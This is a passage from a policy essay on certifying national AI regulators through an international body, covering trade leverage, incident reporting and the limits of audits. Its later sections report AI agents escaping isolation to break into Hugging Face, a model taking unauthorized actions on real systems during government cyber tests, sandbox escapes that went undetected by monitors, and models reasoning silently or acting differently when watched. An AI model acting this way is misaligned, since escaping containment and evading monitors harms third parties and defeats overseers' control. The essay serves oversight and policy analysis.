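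An auditor could hardly count that code as regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national AI rules, generally leaves out voluntary industry commitments because the companies that make them have no mandate to govern.

Foreign auditors would also have trouble examining the federal framework, because the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers using classified tests of their cybersecurity capabilities. The survey of middle powers left out national security rules partly because governments often don't publish them, and researchers cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. IAIO auditors would have the same difficulty with the US framework. The order also doesn't require testing whether models can help with biological weapons, though any minimum standard on public safety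 would probably require such tests.

The United States may yet create something closer to a licence. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Under Hassabis's proposal, examined in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States, which would in effect make the body a licensing authority.

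Auditors would then want to know who funded the regulator and what it could access. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to debt issuers paying the agencies that rated their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Each developer currently decides, release by release, how much access to give outside testers.

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. California, for example, has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. But a bipartisan draft bill released around the time of the June order would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress removed state rules without replacing them with equally strong ones, the United States would move further from certification.

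The European Union comes closest to what Trager and colleagues expected. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, including through fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover.

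The 16-month delay to the Act applies to high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, and leaves the duties for frontier models in place. It would matter little to an IAIO that covers only frontier AI. But it shows that a government can postpone rules after passing them, so auditors should count only duties already in force.

Britain has technical expertise but little legal power over AI companies, almost the opposite of Arvenia, the imaginary applicant with a sound law but nobody who could interpret a data centre's logs. Its AI Security Institute published a report in December 2025 that drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, but companies give the institute access voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Britain could probably correct this faster than Arvenia could train engineers, because passing a law can take months and building expertise takes years.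 Even the institute's experts have found that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

China's rules look more like licensing. Since 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. In practice, they cannot launch without registering. But the assessment largely concerns content, including politically forbidden content, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. An auditor looking for controls on dangerous capabilities might find an effective procedure that officials use mainly for another purpose. China would need to add tests for those capabilities, which is easier than building a procedure from nothing.

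### How ready are other countries?

The broadest recent comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. The writing group came from the conference and from Chinese universities and institutes. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how people judge Chinese regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the project's leaders, also co-wrote the 2023 report on certification.

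The researchers graded 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They treated the top two of five grades as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". The grades probably reflect laws and announcements better than regulators' daily work, because they are based on public information. The researchers warn against using the results as a ranking, so the assessment is more useful for seeing the general pattern than for deciding which country is ahead.

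About two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules, and more than 40 per cent for independent verification and compliance reviews. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth, or roughly five countries, for controlling how companies deploy AI systems. In ICAO's audits, countries likewise score better on aviation law than on making companies fix safety problems.

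If the IAIO required "full compliance" and the standards covered deployment controls, only about five of these countries could pass without further reforms. The share worldwide is probably lower, because 13 of the 24 countries are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had stable arrangements for recognizing one another's certificates and enforcing decisions across borders, so relying on a foreign authority is uncommon in AI too.

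Certification is still possible. When ICAO began auditing states, many had weak regulators, and they learned from the audits what to improve. But by then almost every country had an aviation authority, and states with weak ones could remain members. If an IAIO closed markets to every country that failed certification, it might take years before there were enough certified states to trade with one another.

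### What have governments promised one another?

None of the main diplomatic initiatives commits a government to let outsiders audit its regulator. Trager and colleagues hoped to settle the regime's structure within six months of a global summit, and pointed out that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944. They also acknowledged that negotiations take much longer when countries' interests diverge. At Britain's summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. Three years later there is still no agreement on a certifying body.

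The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, makes some specific promises but has few signatories, and the United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Because the testing covers AI systems, not regulators, a signatory could keep that promise without having a competent regulator.

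The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes far more countries but requires less of them. According to UN India, it is meant to advance common safety measures that would make national rules compatible. At the first meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that "safety travels with the technology" once countries take the same approach to testing, risk and legal responsibility (quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). The same reasoning supports minimum standards. Countries can discuss standards at the Dialogue, but it cannot make them binding.

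Guterres went further on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". According to The Express Tribune, he suggested that they start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. The oversight requirements come closest to the IAIO's purpose, because they could specify what a national regulator must be able to do. But somebody would still have to check whether each regulator met them, and Guterres's appeal is not binding. His term ends in December, and in late November the UN had not yet chosen his successor, who would have to pursue the framework.

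The Barbados summit also showed what many poorer countries want in return for taking part. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South, and for shared regional pools of AI chips. The summit's final statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. An IAIO that offered only to train these countries' inspectors would meet just part of that demand.

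Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027. His proposed Manchester Compact rests on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office asks all nations to support that principle. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). As with the Paris Call, these measures seem to check AI systems, not the governments that oversee them.

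The G20 has added checks on governments in finance and could do the same for AI. In 2009 its leaders established the Financial Stability Board, whose members agree to have their peers periodically review how they regulate banks and markets. The United States and China are both members. Similar reviews of AI regulation would be a modest first version of jurisdictional certification, with published findings but no trade penalty.

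A global AI deal would mean little without the United States and China, the two largest AI powers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both, and *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. The two powers have joined the same AI declarations when the text required little of them, as at Bletchley. To win their support, Britain may have to make the deal so general that auditors would have nothing definite to check.

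### Who would shut out the United States or China?

A trade threat works best against a country that exports a lot but supplies little that other countries need. Neither the United States nor China fits that description.

An uncertified United States would lose sales of AI products and chips in certified countries. It would also fail in one of its declared aims, which is to have American AI, "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. That aim is set out in a presidential order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, July 2025), which also seeks to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by America's adversaries. These aims give the administration a good reason to want access to foreign markets, but also a reason to promote American standards instead of submitting to an international body's.

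The countries shutting it out might lose even more. Suppose that Magna, the very large market in the earlier trade example, also makes the best AI. Companies in Castria pay it $5 billion a year for AI that is worth $12 billion to them, so they gain $7 billion. For the same price, the best certified supplier offers AI worth only $8 billion to them, a gain of $3 billion. Banning Magna's products therefore costs Castria $4 billion a year. If Magna earns $2 billion a year in profit on those sales, Castria loses twice as much as Magna does.

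The ban would cost Castria less if it had a good alternative. If the certified supplier's AI were worth $11.5 billion, Castria would lose only $0.5 billion, a quarter of what Magna would lose. A dominant supplier weakens the threat mainly because its products are better than the next best. Governments that want to be able to exclude a great power would therefore need alternatives in place first, and might need to pay for them.

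Europe's reaction to losing two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests how difficult an import ban would be. The Dutch government could complain about that loss as an American decision. Under an import ban, European governments would themselves cut off their hospitals and companies from every American model.

America's allies do have one much stronger means of pressure. American companies design many of the best AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using Dutch machines. If Taiwan and the Netherlands joined a regime with compulsory export controls, they would have to stop supplying the United States, which has the most AI computing power in the world, if it lost its certificate. They seem very unlikely to do so, because they would lose some of their industries' best customers and both rely heavily on the United States for their security.

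China's losses would depend largely on how broad governments made the import rule. A narrow rule covering only AI models and services would do it relatively little harm. It has a large home market, and several of its leading developers release models that anybody can download for free, so importing governments would have no sale to block. American export controls already restrict China's access to the best chips, so a chip sanction would have less effect, and a certificate alone might not restore that access.

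A wide rule, covering any goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI, would be far more damaging. China exports more than $3.5 trillion worth of goods a year, so if the rule covered only a tenth of them, it would affect at least $350 billion of trade. But importing countries would have to replace Chinese phones, cars and machinery, and their governments would face great pressure to narrow the rule.

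If the United States and China both stayed outside the regime, the certified states would have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and most frontier development would happen outside the regime. If only China stayed outside, the regime could still govern most of that development, but Chinese officials could reasonably see it as an extension of American trade policy. If only the United States stayed outside, the members would have to choose between the AI their companies use and the rules they had agreed to.

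The IAIO may be more likely to certify the United States and China leniently than to face open defiance from them. No government treated the FAA as a failed regulator after the 737 MAX crashes, and FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without putting it on the grey or black list. The IAIO's members could similarly decide that a voluntary American framework was good enough, or give China credit for assessments that mainly concern content. Both countries would then hold certificates and trade would continue, but smaller states would notice that members had lowered the standard to match what the great powers already did.

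### An auditor that rivals could trust

Rivals accept the same auditor in some fields. The United States and China are both members of ICAO and FATF, and both have let FATF assessors from several countries examine how they deal with money laundering. An AI audit is more sensitive because it might reveal what a country's best laboratories can do. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that even an American testing body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The IAIO would see much less if national regulators kept companies' secrets from it, but it would then have to take more of what they reported on trust.

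Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group, which avoids the problem by leaving out the countries that trust one another least. Such a group could begin sooner and test its methods, but its members may not fully trust one another either. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body decide international standards. An IAIO started by American allies would therefore need its own staff and rules, and could not simply adopt a new American regulator's tests.

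A small Western group might also encourage a rival one. China already has the World AI Cooperation Organization, and although its treaty includes no audits, its members could add them later. Arvenia might then need one certificate to sell to American allies and another to sell to China's partners. Needing both would mostly be a nuisance if the two bodies required similar tests, but many countries would have to choose a side if each body refused to recognize regulators that worked with the other.

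The leading AI states are more likely to accept audits if they have reserved seats on the board, because they can then help choose the auditors and object to unfair treatment. But other countries may doubt that the board would ever fail a state with a permanent seat. Trager and colleagues warn that if governance becomes too contentious, the system will be "sclerotic". A board that included both the United States and China could easily spend a year on a standard that developers had made obsolete in six months. Trager and colleagues would balance the powerful states with other board members, and suggest regional quotas for staff. These measures should make the organization more representative, though quotas would not stop governments from pressing their own nationals on the staff for information.

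Helping weaker regulators is probably the most convincing of the replies, because countries would get some experience of the organization before it judges them. A government that has received useful advice may be less inclined to see the audit as a way of protecting foreign companies. But most of the experts would have to come from countries with frontier laboratories, since few people elsewhere have the necessary skills. Arvenia might reasonably worry about what American or Chinese advisers would learn while working at its regulator. Such help would also do little to make the United States and China trust each other.

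Incident reporting seems a good place for founders to start. It is less sensitive than the supervision of training runs, because an auditor can check whether a regulator receives reports, investigates them and warns other countries without learning how a company builds its models. Guterres asked in Barbados for greater openness about serious incidents and near misses, the Paris Call promises alerts, and the proposed Manchester Compact includes incident reporting. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on incident reporting, among other indicators, and only about six had stable arrangements for it. Even an audit of this task alone would therefore give most governments something to improve.

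## Can a national regulator see and contain the risks it vouches for?

An auditor can check that a regulator receives incident reports, but companies can report only what they have noticed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected its protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

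Anthropic also missed, at first, a break-in by one of its own models. Staff searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had entered a real outside system, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, while staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The company found no other cases as serious.

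Few regulators could repeat a search of that size, and they might not want to rely on Claude to look for its own misconduct. Still, the missing case turned up because an outsider was about to look at the records, which is a fairly good argument for outside review.

### Judging a company's safety from its own report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would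 detect a higher risk.

The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their evidence was limited, since they relied entirely on the internal report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

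An IAIO auditor would be judging a regulator that had judged a company's account of its own models. An auditor who saw only public documents would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did.

More access for the reviewer does not necessarily help the auditor. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. The company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If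 a regulator took the company's side in such a dispute, a foreign auditor could not easily tell whether the regulator had been careless or had made a reasonable judgement.

The auditor could more easily judge the terms on which a regulator works. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison on the grounds that METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw the authority it has given them. A national law could fix the last problem by making access compulsory. Without needing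 to understand the models, an IAIO auditor could read that law, count the inspectors and ask about their ties to the company they inspect.

Such an audit would still leave much unknown. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A standard written in 2026 therefore could not require a regulator to prove that the laboratories it oversees were telling the truth.

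A certificate could therefore show that a regulator makes the best checks available, but not that the country's models are safe. In the design's defense, international inspectors would face the same scientific limits. But they would at least see the company's evidence, so the IAIO's auditors would need a right to read some unredacted reviews.

### When a clean report means less

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the working model's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and can step in before that model does harm. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

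On 2 December 2026, AISI reported that models are becoming harder to monitor, drawing on tests of models before their release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had drawn on interviews with 25 experts to warn in May that oversight might weaken. But some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

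*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning does not work in such cases, because the model writes none.

In another experiment, the institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent overall. This was a pre-release version with its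 safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

If models become harder to monitor, a clean report gives an auditor weaker evidence. Suppose one laboratory in five has a serious hidden fault, and a regulator's checks find 60 per cent of such faults. When the checks find nothing, the chance that the laboratory has a fault falls from 20 to about 9 per cent. If the checks find only 30 per cent of faults, the chance after a clean result is about 15 per cent. The regulator may follow the same procedure in both cases, and its report would look the same.

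Minimum standards should therefore cover how well a monitor works as well as whether a company has one. A regulator could have testers plant forbidden actions among a model's ordinary work and count how many the monitor catches. The auditors would then compare catch rates for each new model. The rates might overstate how well the monitor works, because 凤凰网科技 reports that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, and testers can plant only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of.

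Falling monitorability makes such tests necessary, but it does not defeat certification yet. If catch rates for some models became very low, a regulator would have to restrict what those models could do or forbid their use. The IAIO could hardly certify a country that did neither. Defenders can point out that any other oversight system that depends on monitoring would have the same problem.

### Harm that nobody sold

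The proposal enforces its standards through trade, but the best-known AI accident of 2026 did not involve a sale. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. AI agents that were supposed to stay isolated got onto the internet, coordinated with one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that it did not intend to release.

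*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and roughly 700 joined the attack. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible. One OpenAI team had seen some warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of those signs.

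Outside investigators could examine the case only because OpenAI invited them. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, conducted METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. A regulator with legal powers could have set its own dates and asked about events in May.

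Both companies are based in the United States, so no border rule would have applied. Suppose the victim had instead been a company in Dorland, one of the imaginary countries in the earlier trade example. Even if Dorland's customs service had banned every uncertified AI product, the agents would still have got in, because the company had not bought anything from their developer.

This objection is serious if an import ban is meant to keep dangerous products out. It matters less if the ban is meant to make foreign governments regulate their laboratories, since a developer would lose its income from abroad whether the harm came from a product or a test. The sample model licence proposed by Trager and colleagues also applies before training begins, so an internal model above the compute threshold would need one. But Dorland might find the ban harder to defend at the WTO, because it would have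 to show that pressure on a foreign government protects people at home.

To address accidents like the break-in, minimum standards would also have to cover how laboratories test models, with rules on isolation, live monitoring and prompt warnings to possible victims. Otherwise certification could make such accidents more likely, because it would require more tests of dangerous capabilities, and testers often switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do.

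Regulators can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September. An IAIO audit should therefore include the regulator's own test systems, and the IAIO's firm-monitoring service would need the same protections.

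### Open and internal models

Anybody can download an openly released model, and withdrawing a country's certificate would not remove the copies already made. According to Awesome Agents' *LiteLLM compromised*, a US congressional commission found that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that users can also retrain an open model to remove its built-in safeguards and run it on their own machines, where no online platform controls it. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities behind the July break-in soon. Conditional market access therefore fails against dangerous models that are already public, and against later ones from developers who don't depend on foreign sales. Defenders can reply that certified regulators could still stop a dangerous release at home. Members could also forbid cloud companies to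 host certain models, which would stop a hospital from using one but probably not a criminal with a powerful enough computer.

Companies also keep some of their best models for themselves. In mid-July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, so a rule that applied only to models sold or released would have missed it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The EU's AI Act does apply to internal use, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari finds that its duties for the stage at which a company runs the model remain undeveloped. The IAIO could close this gap by requiring national rules to apply from the start of training and throughout internal use. Outside checks have some precedent, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February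 to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies. But participation was voluntary, and a company that never sells AI would have little to fear from a trade ban, so its national regulator would need strong powers of its own.

### Tracing AI through a supply chain

Trager and colleagues propose a ban on goods whose supply chains embody uncertified AI. Read literally, the ban would now cover a very large share of what people buy, because AI tools write much ordinary software and most complicated products contain software. A hospital pump might use 100 software packages from different suppliers. If each supplier had an independent 2 per cent chance of having used an uncertified model, there would be an 87 per cent chance that the pump contained at least one package made with such a model.

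Manufacturers can keep lists of the packages in their products, which are useful when a package turns out to be faulty. Awesome Agents describes two versions of LiteLLM, a package with 97 million downloads a month, that contained code for stealing passwords and other credentials. A company could check its list for those two versions. But the list would not normally record which AI model had helped to write a package, and the programmers might not remember.

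Governments have tried to trace inputs that are just as hard to see. Since 2022 the United States has presumed that goods made even partly in Xinjiang, in western China, involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. Customs officers can sometimes use a laboratory test to indicate where the cotton in a shirt grew. Nobody has an equally good test for the origin of a few hundred lines of code, particularly after a programmer has edited them. If an AI rule put the same burden of proof on importers, most would probably be unable to meet it.

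Governments could choose a narrower rule:

| What the rule would ban | How officials could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified models and paid access to them | Ask who developed the model and where | Models inside other products; free downloads |
| Products that run an uncertified model when people use them | Require a signed declaration and inspect samples | Products that engineers designed or programmed with uncertified AI |
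| Products with safety-critical software written by an uncertified model | Inspect development records in a few industries, such as medical devices | Most other products; undeclared use by subcontractors |
| Anything sold by listed companies | Check the seller's name | Resellers; other companies that use the same models |

A ban on products that run an uncertified model seems the most workable. A manufacturer generally knows which model its robot or medical device depends on, and it could be fined heavily for a false declaration. The ban would need a provision about copies, because a laboratory in Castria might train a small model on the answers of an uncertified one and sell it as its own. Under the sample licence, developers disclose their training data, which would help Castria's regulator notice the copying if the small model was large enough to need a licence.

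The rule would also miss software in which an uncertified model had left a security flaw, whether by accident or on purpose. Governments could require stricter checks of development records for software used in hospitals, power stations and similar places. For most other goods, it makes more sense to test the software itself, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The tracing problem makes the literal ban unworkable, but not a narrower one. Defenders can argue that the 2023 report leaves the details to national law, and that large companies would obey a narrow rule even if officials checked very few products. But they would have to accept that a narrower ban is a weaker penalty, especially against China.

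### Where does civilian AI end?

The July break-in also makes it harder to separate civilian from military AI. Armies and intelligence agencies break into foreign computer networks, and OpenAI's agents did something very similar during a company's test. A general-purpose model that can find flaws in a hospital's software to fix them can find the same flaws for an attacker. A regulator that ignored this ability because it was military would miss one of the main dangers to the public.

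Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to arise first in the private sector, and the known accidents of 2026 are consistent with that. Two AI companies and a civilian government institute ran the tests in which models attacked outside systems. But this evidence is skewed, because an army would be much less likely to publish a report of a similar accident.

Civilian regulators also depend on security agencies. The UK institute rebuilt its test systems with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. An IAIO auditor checking whether those systems were secure would be asking about work GCHQ had helped with, and Britain might not want to explain that work to a team that included Russian or Chinese officials.

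A certificate would largely not cover an army's own use of a model. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the point of use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that was itself running the model.

A government could also exploit the exemption for its military or intelligence AI. Arvenia might declare its laboratory's next model a defence project, skip the licence, and let the laboratory sell a version to banks two years later. The standards could prevent this by requiring a full set of tests and the original training records before any military model enters civilian use.

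The IAEA has a procedure for a similar problem. Under its standard agreement, a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as fueling a submarine reactor. The country must tell the agency and keep it informed of the total amount withdrawn. Australia and Brazil have opened talks with the agency about such arrangements for their planned submarines.

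For AI, a state could report how much computing power it had exempted without saying what it was for. If Arvenia reported that 1,000 of its specialised chips had spent 30 days on defence work, the auditors would know that this was enough to train a model that would otherwise need a licence, but they would learn nothing about the model itself.

The overlap between civilian and military AI limits what a certificate can cover, but it could still cover the companies that develop most frontier models. Defenders can add that supervising a model carefully before an army receives it makes it safer for military users too. But the United States and China would probably refuse to report how much computing they exempt from supervision, since the total would help each estimate what the other's armed forces were building. Auditors would then have to certify the civilian regulator without knowing how much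 of the country's AI it was allowed to see.
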